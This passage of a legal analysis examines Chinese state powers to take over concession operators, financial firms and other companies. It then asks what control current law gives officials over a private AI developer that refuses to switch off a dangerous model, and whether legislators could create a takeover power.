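- stops the service without permission and seriously harms the public interest and safety
- does something else that laws or regulations prohibit

Article 25 requires a hearing when the authority cancels a concession and takes over, but does not mention one for an emergency takeover without cancellation. The measures set no time limit and, unlike the regulation on securities firms, do not list what the officials in charge may do.

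These measures let officials run the concession project, but not the rest of the company's business. If a gas company supplies three cities and one city government takes over, the company loses control of that city's network and keeps the other two. Its board and shareholders' meeting continue to function, because the measures do not provide for suspending them. The distinction between project and company matters less when a company exists only to run one plant, as many concession companies do.

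The case for such a power is that residents have only one water pipe, so somebody has to keep it working. The operator has also accepted the government's conditions in return for the concession. The model contract for piped gas, *城市管道燃气特许经营协议*, lists the 2004 measures as its basis and has separate chapters on cancelling the concession and ending the contract. A retailer or software company with an ordinary business licence may matter just as much to its customers, but it has signed no contract that would let a city take it over.

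The operator's agreement matters because the 2004 measures are only a ministry rule, and Article 10 of the Administrative Compulsion Law bars ministry rules from creating compulsory administrative measures. The law defines these measures to include temporary control of a company's property to prevent harm, which seems to cover a temporary takeover. If an operator challenged a takeover, the city would have a weak case if it relied on the 2004 measures alone. It would have a stronger case if it relied on the concession contract or a higher-ranking law.

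The newer national measures, *基础设施和公用事业特许经营管理办法* (2024), rely even more on the contract. They cover a wider range of projects, including energy, transport, water management, sport and tourism. No article gives the authorities a takeover power, but Article 20 requires each concession contract to include a plan for temporary takeover, so the parties must settle in advance when and how it would happen. If events such as a natural disaster prevent the operator from continuing, Article 51 requires the government body in charge of the project to keep the service going, but does not specify how.

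The 2024 measures also encourage concessions for "new" infrastructure, which in Chinese policy includes facilities such as data centres. A computing centre that a city commissioned as a concession, with users paying for the service, could therefore have a takeover plan. The measures would not cover a company that built its own data centre without a concession.

#### A takeover that went wrong

The takeover of a wastewater plant in Renhuai, a liquor-making city in Guizhou province, shows how little protection an operator may have in practice. In August 2017 the city authorised a contract for the plant with a group of companies that included Chongqing Taike, an environmental firm. Chongqing Taike controlled the project company, which began trial operations in January 2021. On 10 June 2022 the city sent notice that it was ending the contract, and took over the plant. It believed the project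 company had seriously breached the contract by treating too little wastewater, and that there was a risk of overflows and burst pipes.

Chongqing Taike's founder, Tang Xiance, told the media that the company had invested 800 million yuan in the plant and that officials had driven its staff out. He said a court refused to uphold the notice ending the contract, yet more than three years later the investors still could not enter the plant. Press reports in September 2025 led Zunyi, the city that oversees Renhuai, to investigate. *“投资8亿元建厂被强行接管”通报来了* (2026), a newspaper report, reprints Zunyi's findings that Renhuai had acted unlawfully by taking over without notice or a hearing, and that the contract did not permit it to end the agreement as it did.

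Yang and Liu (2026) report in *Renhuai govt beaks laws in its takeover of wastewater treatment plant* that investigators also found problems with the company's finances and safety failures that led to two deaths. Renhuai returned the plant on 4 February 2026, and Zunyi referred suspected violations to the disciplinary authorities.

The takeover had lasted almost three years and eight months, well beyond the two-year limit for a bank. The investigators did not decide whether the risk of pollution would have justified an emergency takeover if the city had followed proper procedure. They also did not name the rules that Renhuai had broken, but the city had both taken over the plant and ended the contract, and the 2004 measures require a hearing in that case. It took press coverage and intervention by a higher level of government to get the plant back, even though, if Tang's account of the court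 case is right, the operator had already won in court.

Renhuai at least gave a reason connected with the service. Leng's *When the Market Fails to Serve Politics* examines why city governments take over private bus firms that have provided cheap transport for decades, even when state provision strains local budgets. Using data on 233 cities, Leng links the takeovers to officials' career advancement. These takeovers go further than temporary management because they return bus services to state hands. But if officials have personal reasons to want control of a business, a hearing before they take it serves a real purpose.

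#### What the operator can recover

Under Article 41 of the 2024 measures, the operator's right to compensation depends on who caused the contract to end early. If the government caused it, the government takes back the project and pays fair and reasonable compensation. If the operator caused it, the operator hands over the assets as agreed, settles its debts and pays for its breach. It must also help keep the service running during the handover.

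The operator can sue. According to China Justice Observer's summary of rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2019, a government concession is an administrative agreement, a contract that a government body signs to carry out its administrative work or provide a public service. In *论公私法混合契约*, an article on contracts that mix public and private law, Yu (2025) argues that the type of dispute should decide which law applies, so administrative law would govern a city's decision to take over a plant and civil law would govern an argument over an unpaid bill. The 2024 measures make a broadly similar distinction. They also require both sides to keep performing the contract during a dispute, but this does little for an operator that has already lost its plant.

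Compensation is hard to predict because courts have used several methods when a government ends an agreement early. Zeng (2025), in *行政协议解除之补偿范围研究*, finds that these include the value of the assets invested, their market value, expected profits and part of the direct losses. If an operator had invested 500 million yuan and would have earned another 200 million in profit, a court that counted only the investment would award much less than one that included the profit. Zeng argues that courts should follow the contract where it covers compensation, and otherwise start from what the operator would have gained if the agreement had continued. That would give governments a reason to think harder before ending a concession, although an operator that had caused a dangerous failure should not receive its expected profits.

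### Requisition and expropriation

Requisition (*zhengyong*) means that the state compulsorily uses private property for a time, while expropriation (*zhengshou*) permanently transfers the property to the state. Article 13 of the Constitution allows both in the public interest, but only in accordance with law and with compensation. It does not specify which officials may take what, so officials need a more detailed statute to authorize them.

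| Provision | Trigger | What the state can take | Duration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 13 | The public interest, as provided by law | Citizens' private property | Temporary or permanent | Required |
| Civil Code, Article 243 | The public interest | Collectively owned land, buildings and other immovable property | Permanent | Required, with specific rules for land and homes |
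| Civil Code, Article 245 | An urgent need such as disaster relief or epidemic control | Immovable and movable property | Until the use ends | For the requisition and for damage or loss |
| Emergency Response Law, 2024 text | A natural disaster, accident, public health emergency or threat to social order | Equipment, facilities, sites, vehicles and other property | Until the use or the emergency response ends | Fair and reasonable |
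| National Defence Mobilisation Law, 2010 text | National or partial mobilisation, when reserves cannot meet the need | Facilities, equipment, sites and other materials | Until the use ends | For direct economic loss and for property lost or beyond repair |

None of these provisions mentions taking a company or its shares. The Civil Code's article on expropriation covers only land, buildings and other immovable property. Its article on requisition also covers movable property, such as machines and vehicles. The code recognises shareholders' rights in a separate article, so the natural reading is that shares are neither immovable nor movable property.

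This limit matters because expropriating a company's shares would give the state more control than a takeover does. As the new owner, the state could appoint the directors under ordinary company law and keep the company permanently. The constitutional phrase "private property" is broad enough to include shares, but China's detailed expropriation procedures deal with land and buildings. The Foreign Investment Law allows the state to expropriate a foreign investor's "investment" in special circumstances, and an investment would normally include shares. But the state must act in accordance with law and follow a legally prescribed procedure, and the article that allows expropriation does not set one out.

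#### Emergencies

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments at county level and above requisition property they urgently need to deal with an emergency. Under Article 76, they can also require companies that make essential goods or rescue supplies to organise production and guarantee supply.

Suppose a city facing an epidemic requisitions a warehouse and vans from a medical mask maker and orders the company to keep producing. The city decides how to use the warehouse and vans and, to some extent, what the factory makes, but the company's managers still hire workers, buy cloth and sign contracts. If the managers refuse to cooperate, the city can order them to comply, and serious cases can lead to penalties, but the city cannot use the requisition articles to replace them.

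The city would have to return the warehouse and vans and pay compensation for masks that hospitals had already used. The law also requires emergency measures to match the likely harm, and officials who have several options must choose one that does less damage to people's rights. This is an express proportionality rule, the kind of limit Su wants for financial takeovers.

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, in a single decision covering 15 laws, but does not describe the changes. The 2024 articles described here may therefore have changed and need to be checked against the amended text.

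#### National defence

The National Defence Mobilisation Law has a much higher threshold. Under the 2010 text, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. Once mobilisation has begun, local governments can requisition civilian property if official reserves fall short. The law also provides for designated companies to switch to military production or expand it.

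The 2010 text went further in its chapter on special measures. It allowed the state to impose "control" (*guanzhi*) on whole industries, including finance, telecommunications, information networks and energy, but only during mobilisation. The law did not define control, which could mean rationing an industry's products or setting priorities for its customers. A government might argue that it also included giving direct orders to a company's managers. Of the laws in this section, this one comes closest to a general power to direct private companies, but it did not provide for a takeover group or for suspending a company's board.

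The legislature adopted a revised defense mobilization law in August 2026, which took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the new law has 82 articles and clarifies the responsibilities of military and civilian authorities. Its rules on requisition and control may differ from those of 2010, so the older article numbers are no longer reliable.

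### Companies that own financial firms

Financial regulators can also reach a company outside finance through the financial firms it owns. Since November 2020, PBoC rules have required some owners of financial firms to set up a financial holding company, a separate company that holds and manages their stakes in those firms. The requirement applies to an owner that controls at least two types of financial institution, if the institutions are large enough. For a group without a bank, the main threshold is 100 billion yuan in assets.

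Article 22 of the Draft Financial Law would put this duty into a law but leave the exact conditions to other rules. Regulators could then take over the holding company itself under Article 65.

Suppose a carmaker controls an insurer and a trust company with combined assets of 150 billion yuan. It would have to place its stakes in a financial holding company. If regulators took over that company, the takeover group could exercise the holding company's shareholder rights in the insurer and the trust company, including the right to help choose their directors. The car factories would be unaffected, because they belong to the parent. But under the 2020 rules, the parent can itself become the financial holding company if financial assets make up at least 85% of the corporate group's total, and a takeover would then apply to the parent.

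Many technology companies own a payment business rather than a bank or insurer. Article 3 of the draft also counts non-bank payment institutions as financial institutions. The operator of a payment app could therefore face a takeover under Article 65, though that article may also need support from an industry law. Here too, the power would cover only the licensed payment company, not its parent's other businesses.

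The draft's power to require group support for a systemically important firm would extend to its parent company. For example, the carmaker might have to let the insurer keep using the carmaker's computer systems. That could be expensive for the carmaker, but its managers would still run it.

The draft's general supervisory powers also reach beyond financial firms. Article 54 lets financial regulators supervise listed companies, their controllers and the companies they control. Under Article 56, regulators can act against any organisation or individual that breaks financial laws or the regulators' rules, including by ordering changes of directors and managers. Read literally, these articles would let the securities regulator order a listed manufacturer that had falsified its accounts to replace its chief executive, though the company would choose the replacement. A court might read Article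 56 more narrowly, because some of its measures make sense only for financial firms.

The draft's takeover power does not extend to technology companies that only supply banks. The draft classes information technology providers as third-party service providers, which financial regulators can inspect and investigate together with the ministry for the provider's industry.

### Non-financial companies "involving financial risks"

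The most uncertain provision, Article 66 of the draft, concerns companies that are not financial institutions but whose failure could cause financial trouble. It makes a company's home province and the State Council department for its industry responsible for resolving a non-financial enterprise "involving financial risks", with the financial regulators cooperating. *From Sectoral to Unified*, a Han Kun commentary (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2026), assigns the provincial role to industry authorities in its table of responsibilities, but the draft's Chinese text assigns it to the province itself.

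The draft does not define "involving financial risks". The phrase would probably cover a property developer that owed money to dozens of banks, or a retailer that had sold investment products to the public. It could also cover almost any large borrower. The question is whether the authorities responsible for such a company could use the measures in Article 67, which include takeover.

On the narrow reading, the state could not take over a non-financial company. Article 65 sets out grounds for taking over only financial institutions, and Article 67 lets a takeover group exercise the management powers of "the financial institution being resolved". Article 67 also authorizes the financial regulators to use its measures, but they would have only a cooperating role if the company were non-financial. The list of firms against which provinces may use the measures does not include non-financial companies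 either.

The broad reading starts from the chapter's purpose, which is to resolve financial risk wherever it arises. A province responsible for a failing developer could do little without powers over it. Several measures in Article 67, such as disposing of assets and liabilities, do not expressly refer to financial institutions. An official could also argue that the article's catch-all item allows the State Council to approve the takeover of a developer.

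The narrow reading is better. Zheng and colleagues note that private investment funds are not financial institutions, yet the draft expressly extends the resolution measures to the managers of such funds. Because the drafters made this extension explicit, their omission of non-financial companies looks deliberate. Under the broad reading, the government could also take control of an ordinary company and, because Article 67 removes the need for shareholder approval, sell its business without a vote. A legislature that intended to grant such a drastic power would probably do so openly, with grounds and a time limit.

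The catch-all remains a risk because it sets no limit on what the State Council may approve. A sentence restricting Article 67 to the firms it names would remove that risk. The second draft may well have kept the March wording.

On the narrow reading, Article 66 would still prevent a province and a ministry from each leaving a failing developer to the other. But they would have to rely on powers found elsewhere, such as industry licensing rules, or help the company negotiate with its creditors and take it to a bankruptcy court.

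### Working groups without a takeover statute

Governments have also sent working groups into large private companies without any takeover statute, usually relying on the company's consent. HNA Group, an airline and property conglomerate, announced in February 2020 that Hainan province had formed a joint working group at HNA's request to help it deal with its debts. The group's head, Gu Gang, became HNA's executive chairman, so his authority to manage it came from a company post. Guangdong province gave a similar explanation when it sent a working group to the property developer Evergrande in December 2021. Smaller cases can be less formal. Yicai Global's *Shangqiu Gov't Steps In* reports that in February 2023 the city of Shangqiu assigned a special team to help a bus operator that had announced it would stop running. The operator then withdrew its decision, according to Caixin's *China's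 Struggling Bus Operators Highlight Fiscal Woes of Local Governments* (2023). Consent is a sound legal basis for advice, and a company can appoint an official as a director if it follows its own rules. But a company that needs state-owned banks to extend its loans can hardly refuse. Without a takeover decision, there is also no statutory time limit and no obvious decision for a shareholder to challenge. If the board withdrew its consent, however, the working group would have no authority of its own to sign contracts for the company.

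## What control does present law give over an AI developer?

Chinese officials can order an AI developer to fix a fault, suspend a service it offers to the public, fine it, block its sale to a foreign buyer and, for certain breaches, withdraw its business licence. None of the main rules in force in late 2026 lets them appoint people to run the company, as a financial regulator can at a bank.

China still has no national AI statute. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, regulators rely on separate rules for particular technologies and uses, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. Ministries and agencies issue these rules, and most of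 the heavier penalties are in the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### Rules written for AI

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA reproduces in English. They apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. Under Article 19, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Article 21 refers most violations to the general laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

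Article 2 of these measures excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to them.

The suspension power may also be weaker than it looks, because the measures are only ministry rules. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, if no law or State Council regulation covers a breach, a ministry rule may create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A developer could argue that suspension is a harsher penalty than the ministries may create. The authorities would probably reply that suspension corrects a breach rather than punishing it. Both arguments are inferred from the texts, not drawn from court rulings.

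#### Filing

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which use models that others have already filed, had registered with local offices.

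A filing works much like a permit, though it is not formally one. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which created the filing system, allow the CAC to cancel a filing that a company obtained by deception. For other breaches, the CAC can suspend updates to the service's information and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan.

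#### Newer rules

Measures on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. If a provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to stop the service and can fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach endangers life and health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These amounts match the State Council's general ceilings for fines that ministries create on their own authority, and they would hardly deter a large developer.

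The ethics review measures of March 2026 matter more for control, because they cover research as well as public services. A company doing AI work that raises ethical risks needs an ethics committee, which reviews the work first. Outside experts must then review three high-risk kinds of system, as Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains:

- systems joining people and machines that strongly affect emotions or health
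- models able to steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is critical

A developer that has already filed its algorithm can skip the expert stage if the filing included an ethics review. The most likely sanction for ignoring the review is in Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, which lets the authorities order a correction. They can also terminate the work if it received public money or produced unlawful gains. A privately funded research project with no unlawful gains therefore seems to face only an order to correct.

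### The general laws

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026), applies to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes practically every AI developer. Under Article 58, provincial or higher authorities that find a significant security risk can summon the head of the company, which must then remove the risk as they require. None of the penalty articles mentions Article 58, so the authorities would have to punish a refusal as a breach of some other duty, such as the duty in Article 27 to deal promptly with security risks.

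The penalties depend on the type of breach. A company that fails to protect its network can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe, but the article on such failures does not let the authorities close the business. A company that ignores an order to stop transmitting prohibited information can lose its app, its permits or its business licence. An AI developer can therefore be punished more harshly if its chatbot spreads banned political content than if it leaves its servers open to attack.

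The law also defines cybersecurity as keeping networks reliable and protecting their data. That definition covers the risk from a model that helps users break into computer systems, but it fits poorly when a model helps them make a dangerous pathogen, because they could do that without harming any network.

The Data Security Law of 2021 governs how companies handle data. A company that breaches its rules on "core data", the category most important to the state, can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its business licence if the breach harms national security or development. The Personal Information Protection Law has the strongest penalties for managers. In serious cases, the authorities can bar those responsible from serving as directors or senior managers for a period, but the company chooses their replacements.

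| Rules | Strongest order against the company | Power over managers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Suspend the service | None of their own |
| Algorithm rules (2022) | Suspend updates; fine up to 100,000 yuan; cancel a filing obtained by deception | None |
| Human-like AI measures (2026) | Stop the service; fine up to 200,000 yuan | Summon the company's head |
| Cybersecurity Law | Fine up to 10 million yuan; withdraw the business licence for listed breaches | Summon and fine; job bans for people punished over cyberattacks |
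| Data Security Law | Fine up to 10 million yuan; withdraw the business licence | Summon and fine |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Fine up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; withdraw the business licence | Fine; temporary ban from senior posts |

Withdrawing a business licence dissolves the company. Under the Company Law, the directors then normally carry out the liquidation, but the authority that withdrew the licence can ask a court to appoint a liquidation group. Such an appointment is the closest the general rules come to putting outsiders in charge of a developer. The group's task would be to wind the company up, so appointing one would be a poor way to keep a useful service running or to have engineers repair a model.

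### Control over sales and ownership

Officials have more power over who may buy an AI developer than over who manages it. Foreign investors must notify the NDRC's security review office before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. Zhou (2026), a partner at the law firm JunHe, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that an investor can have control with less than half the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, about five months in total, and the office can extend the last stage in special circumstances.

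The office can approve an investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits one, it can order the parties to sell shares or assets and return to their position before the investment. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful review decision final, so an investor has little prospect of overturning it in court.

#### The Manus decision

The best-documented recent intervention in an AI company used this review. A Chinese team founded Manus, which makes AI agents, and the company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus still had active affiliates in Beijing that were not legally separate from the rest of the business, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026).

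On 27 April 2026 the NDRC announced that the review office had prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to undo the deal. According to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the only legal basis the NDRC stated was "in accordance with laws and regulations". The NDRC gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes, did not name Meta. Because the review office issued the decision, the law firm O'Melveny infers that the authorities relied mainly on the foreign investment review measures. That inference seems safe, since the office's job is to run this review.

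According to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, Beijing had never publicly used this kind of review before, and the NDRC chose it over antitrust law or export controls. Zhou suggests that officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American competitor, and that they saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation.

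The decision applied to a deal worth billions and a company headquartered abroad, but it only determined who could not own Manus. It did not give the NDRC a board seat or a say in which products Manus should make. The review also covers only foreign investment, so a developer with entirely Chinese owners would fall outside it, however dangerous its models were.

#### Export controls

China also requires a licence to export certain technologies. TechNode describes core AI algorithms as restricted technologies under the export catalogue. That description is somewhat broad, because the catalogue lists specific technologies and a developer's work would have to match one of them. If it does, the authorities can refuse a licence and so stop the developer from transferring the technology abroad. Zhou thinks they may apply the same control to models, source code and training methods.

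The export rules cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They may not cover a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, since free publication is not obviously any of these. Even where the rules apply, refusing an export licence would not stop a developer from using a model inside China.

#### Special management shares

A special management share is a small state stake, often 1%, that carries unusual rights, such as a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. The Party leadership proposed such shares for state media companies in 2013, and rules from 2017 extended the idea to qualifying internet news services. The AI rules above do not require these shares, but some companies that now develop AI have them.

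In 2020 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an operating subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company, for about 10.7 million yuan. Weibo disclosed that the investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions on content and future financing. In 2021 another state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, a leading AI developer that owns the video app Douyin, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

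Such a share would give the state early knowledge of a developer's plans and perhaps a way to block them, but it would not let the state run the company. On a board of three, the other two directors can outvote the state's director, and a veto can only block decisions. A veto over content might not cover an engineering decision, such as whether to continue training a model. The rights also apply only in the company that granted them, so the state's director has no vote on a model that a different subsidiary owns.

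The state also needs the existing owners' agreement to get the share, because they have to sell or issue it and accept its special rights. It could bargain for similar rights whenever it invests public money in a developer. China has a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, and Caixin reported in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a group of projects. But the state must obtain such rights before it needs them, since a company already defying regulators has no reason to grant them.

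### Could the state requisition a developer's assets?

Requisition, the compulsory temporary use of property, applies easily to a developer's physical assets. The Civil Code's article on requisition covers a data centre, which is a building, and the chips, servers and generators inside, which are movable property. A city that urgently needed computing power in an epidemic could requisition the data centre for a month. If the developer rented its computing power, as many do, the city would requisition the machines from the cloud company that owns them.

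Using requisition to stop a dangerous model is harder to justify, because the power is for property that officials need to use. If officials took a developer's chips only to keep them switched off, the developer could argue that they did not need to use the chips. Officials could reply that preventing harm is part of an emergency response. That reply has some force if the model is already causing serious damage, but less if the harm is only predicted.

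Requisition powers cover the model itself less clearly. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers stored in computer files that determine how it responds. The Civil Code divides physical things into movable and immovable property, and in Article 127 leaves the protection of data to other laws. A requisition of "movable property" is therefore more naturally read as excluding weights. The Emergency Response Law also mentions the broader "other property", but its examples are all physical.

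Requisition also depends on the state being able to give the property back. A city can return a server, but returning a file of model weights does not restore the company's exclusive control if the city, or anyone who worked for it, has kept a copy. Compensation would also be difficult, because the weights may be worth billions as long as competitors do not have them, and a leak during the requisition could cost the company far more than the temporary use was worth.

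Copyright and trade secret law protect a developer's source code. The Patent Law allows compulsory licences in an emergency or for the public interest, but a patent licence gives no right to a company's unpublished code or weights. If officials requisitioned the servers, they would have a copy of both, but that would not clearly entitle them to run the model. The company might also have encrypted the files or kept other copies elsewhere.

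Staff are not property, so outside a mobilisation the requisition articles do not let officials order a developer's engineers to work for them. Officials could hold a complete copy of a model and still need the engineers who know how it works. The 2010 text of the National Defence Mobilisation Law allowed the government to call on citizens for certain duties during a mobilisation, but its 2026 replacement may differ. The requisition articles do not mention AI, so these conclusions about models and staff are inferences from general property law.

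### A developer that refuses to stop

Suppose a private company, Developer B, offers a chatbot to the public and runs it in its own data centre. It pays its debts on time. In March 2027, regulators find that its newest model can plan and carry out attacks on the software that controls power grids. They ask the company to switch the model off, and its chief executive refuses.

On the first day, officials could lawfully:

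- summon the chief executive and require the company to remove the risk, under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law
- inspect the service and demand explanations of its data and algorithms, under the 2023 measures
- suspend the public service, because the case is serious and the company has refused to correct it
- stop Developer B's Chinese managers leaving the country, if the responsible State Council department decides that their departure could seriously harm national security
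- seize servers as evidence and detain suspects, if the police have opened a criminal case

The police would have the strongest position if attacks had already begun. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone to give technical support to people they know are endangering cybersecurity. If Developer B knew that its customers were attacking a power grid and continued to serve them, the police could detain those directly responsible for up to 15 days without a criminal charge. For five years, the people punished could not hold key network posts. This ban might remove the chief technology officer, but the company would appoint the successor.

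With the State Council's approval, officials could also restrict network communications in a particular region. This would be a crude way to isolate one data centre, because it would also cut off other users in the region.

Regulators would need more than a day to withdraw Developer B's business licence. They would first have to find a breach for which the law allows this penalty, and Developer B could demand a hearing before they decided.

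If the company takes the chatbot offline but keeps the model running for its own staff, the 2023 measures no longer apply. The Cybersecurity Law still does, because the company operates a network. Officials could argue that a model able to attack power grids is a security risk that Article 27 requires the company to address, though even this argument would be weak if the danger were biological. If the company still refused to act, the usual penalty would be a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, rising to 10 million only after exceptionally severe consequences.

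Chinese law has a better tool for dangerous factories. Article 70 of the Work Safety Law lets the safety authority have a business's electricity cut off if the business ignores an order to stop work and there is a real danger of an accident. Officials might try to apply this to Developer B's data centre, but the article is about production accidents, and applying it to an attack on a distant power grid would stretch it considerably.

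For the following steps, officials would need a new law or the company's consent:

- appointing someone to manage Developer B and sign contracts in its name
- suspending its board and shareholders' meeting
- directing its engineers to retrain the model or build safeguards into it
- holding the only copies of the weights and source code, outside a criminal case
- keeping the safe parts of the business open under new management
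- selling the business or changing its owners

Bankruptcy law would not help either, because Developer B is solvent. If a bank in a credit crisis defied its regulator in the same way, the regulator could take the first three steps, though its authority to suspend the shareholders' meeting is doubtful.

### Does informal pressure make a formal power unnecessary?

Some would argue that this list hardly matters in China, because no chief executive would refuse officials for long. A developer needs filings, permits, loans from state-owned banks and often government customers, and officials can make all of these harder to get. Its managers also face personal risks. Chambers reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, is under criminal prosecution for pornographic content that the AI generated. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials in the Manus case called the two founders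 to Beijing for meetings in March and then barred them from leaving China. The NDRC announced its decision about a month later.

This argument is strong when applied to stopping an activity. If officials only wanted Developer B to switch off its model, a few telephone calls would probably work faster than any statute and would avoid a public announcement that might alarm customers and investors.

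Pressure is less useful once somebody has to run the company. If Developer B's chief executive gives in and lets an official make the decisions, a cloud provider that receives an order from that official cannot tell whether the company will have to pay for it. Only the company's legal representative, or somebody the company has authorised, can bind it. A bank lending the company money to keep operating has the same problem. HNA solved this by giving the head of its working group a company post, but that required the company's agreement.

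Creditors and shareholders who were not party to the conversation are even harder to deal with, because an official's instruction does not suspend a creditor's right to demand payment or oblige a shareholder to accept a sale. Many Chinese technology companies raise money through a parent registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, whose foreign shareholders can sue its directors there. If those directors were sued for losing control of the Chinese business, a published decision under a statute would be a much stronger defence than an unrecorded conversation. A foreign court might not recognise the Chinese takeover, but it would at least have a legal act to consider.

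The Manus case also shows that pressure on individuals is not always enough. According to Quartz, former Manus employees kept working at Meta's offices in Singapore while their founders could not leave China. The parties did not have to undo the sale until a formal decision required it.

Officials seem to want more than pressure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. That is not a call for a takeover power, and he may have meant only stricter supervision.

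## Could China create a takeover power for AI developers, and what would it need?

China's legislature could give the state a power to take over AI developers, and in an emergency it could do so in a single session. The State Council would find it much harder to create the power by regulation, especially since March 2026. The government had not published a draft of a national AI law by 5 December 2026. A drafter could copy some of the banking rules almost word for word, but others depend on features of banks that AI companies don't share.

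### Who could enact it

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows only a law to govern certain matters, including the requisition and expropriation of non-state property, the basic civil and economic systems, and the litigation system. A bank-style takeover of an AI developer could affect all of these, because it would displace a board chosen under the Company Law, put the company's property under officials' control and perhaps pause lawsuits against it. The Standing Committee could pass a law authorizing such takeovers, as it passed the Commercial Bank Law, because only "basic laws" have to go to the full NPC.

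Article 33 lets the Standing Committee vote on a bill after one reading in an emergency, and the Council of Chairpersons can decide not to publish the draft for comment. The committee can also hold more sessions than usual; it held two in February 2026. If Developer B, the hypothetical company whose model can attack power grids, refused to switch the model off in March 2027, a statute could be in force within weeks. But legislators might have no time to settle details that have held up the financial bills for years.

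Until 2026 the State Council could have tried to create the power by regulation instead. In 1985 the NPC authorised it to make provisional rules on economic reform and opening up. According to Wang Hanbin's official explanation of the decision, this was because reform kept raising questions that were too new for the legislature to settle but too urgent to leave alone. The rules could depart from specific provisions of existing laws but not from their basic principles. The government used the authority widely. A State Council (2015) news page reports that regulations, rather than laws, governed 15 of China's 18 taxes, and traces this to the 1985 decision.

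The NPC ended the authority on 12 March 2026, when it declared 35 old instruments lapsed, according to NPC Observer (2026). The Standing Committee's report on the clean-up of laws (2026) describes the 1985 decision as no longer suited to the needs of further reform. Measures already taken under it remain valid. The regulation on securities firms would be unaffected in any case, because it is based on the Securities Law and the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law.

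Officials could have argued that the 1985 authority allowed an AI takeover regulation, but the argument would have been doubtful, because the rule that a company's own organs manage it is close to a basic principle of company law. They now have two other routes to a regulation.

The first is a new authorisation under Articles 12 and 13 of the Legislation Law. It must specify its purpose, scope and duration, which is normally no more than five years. It cannot cover restrictions on personal freedom or the judicial system, so a regulation made this way could not create exit bans for managers and probably could not let courts stay lawsuits. An authorisation would suit a trial of the power, but it still requires a vote by the legislature.

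The second route is Article 10 of the Administrative Compulsion Law, which lets the State Council create some compulsory measures by regulation when a matter is within its functions and no law exists on it. A government lawyer could argue that AI is such a matter. But the article excludes measures that only a law may create, and a power to replace a private company's management is very likely one of them.

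If China passed an AI law without a takeover clause, a takeover power could also become harder to create by this route. Under Article 11 of the Compulsion Law, when a law contains no compulsory measures, a regulation cannot add them unless the law leaves specific measures to the State Council.

The State Council can still require much of companies by regulation. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes new rules on the security of industrial and supply chains. Companies in listed "key areas" may face closer monitoring and, in some emergencies, mandatory coordination of their operations. The government had not published the list by June, but the firm expects it to cover sectors important to technology and national security, which could include AI. Coordination could mean telling a chip supplier which customers to serve first, but it would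 not naturally include replacing the supplier's chief executive.

### Does running a company count as requisition?

Whether a takeover counts as a requisition matters mainly for compensation, because a takeover power probably needs a law either way. A requisition lets officials use a company's property, whereas a takeover group manages the company in its own name, and the company keeps its property and any profit. The Constitution requires compensation for a requisition, but the banking and insurance laws provide none for a takeover, so the legislature presumably regarded takeover as something different.

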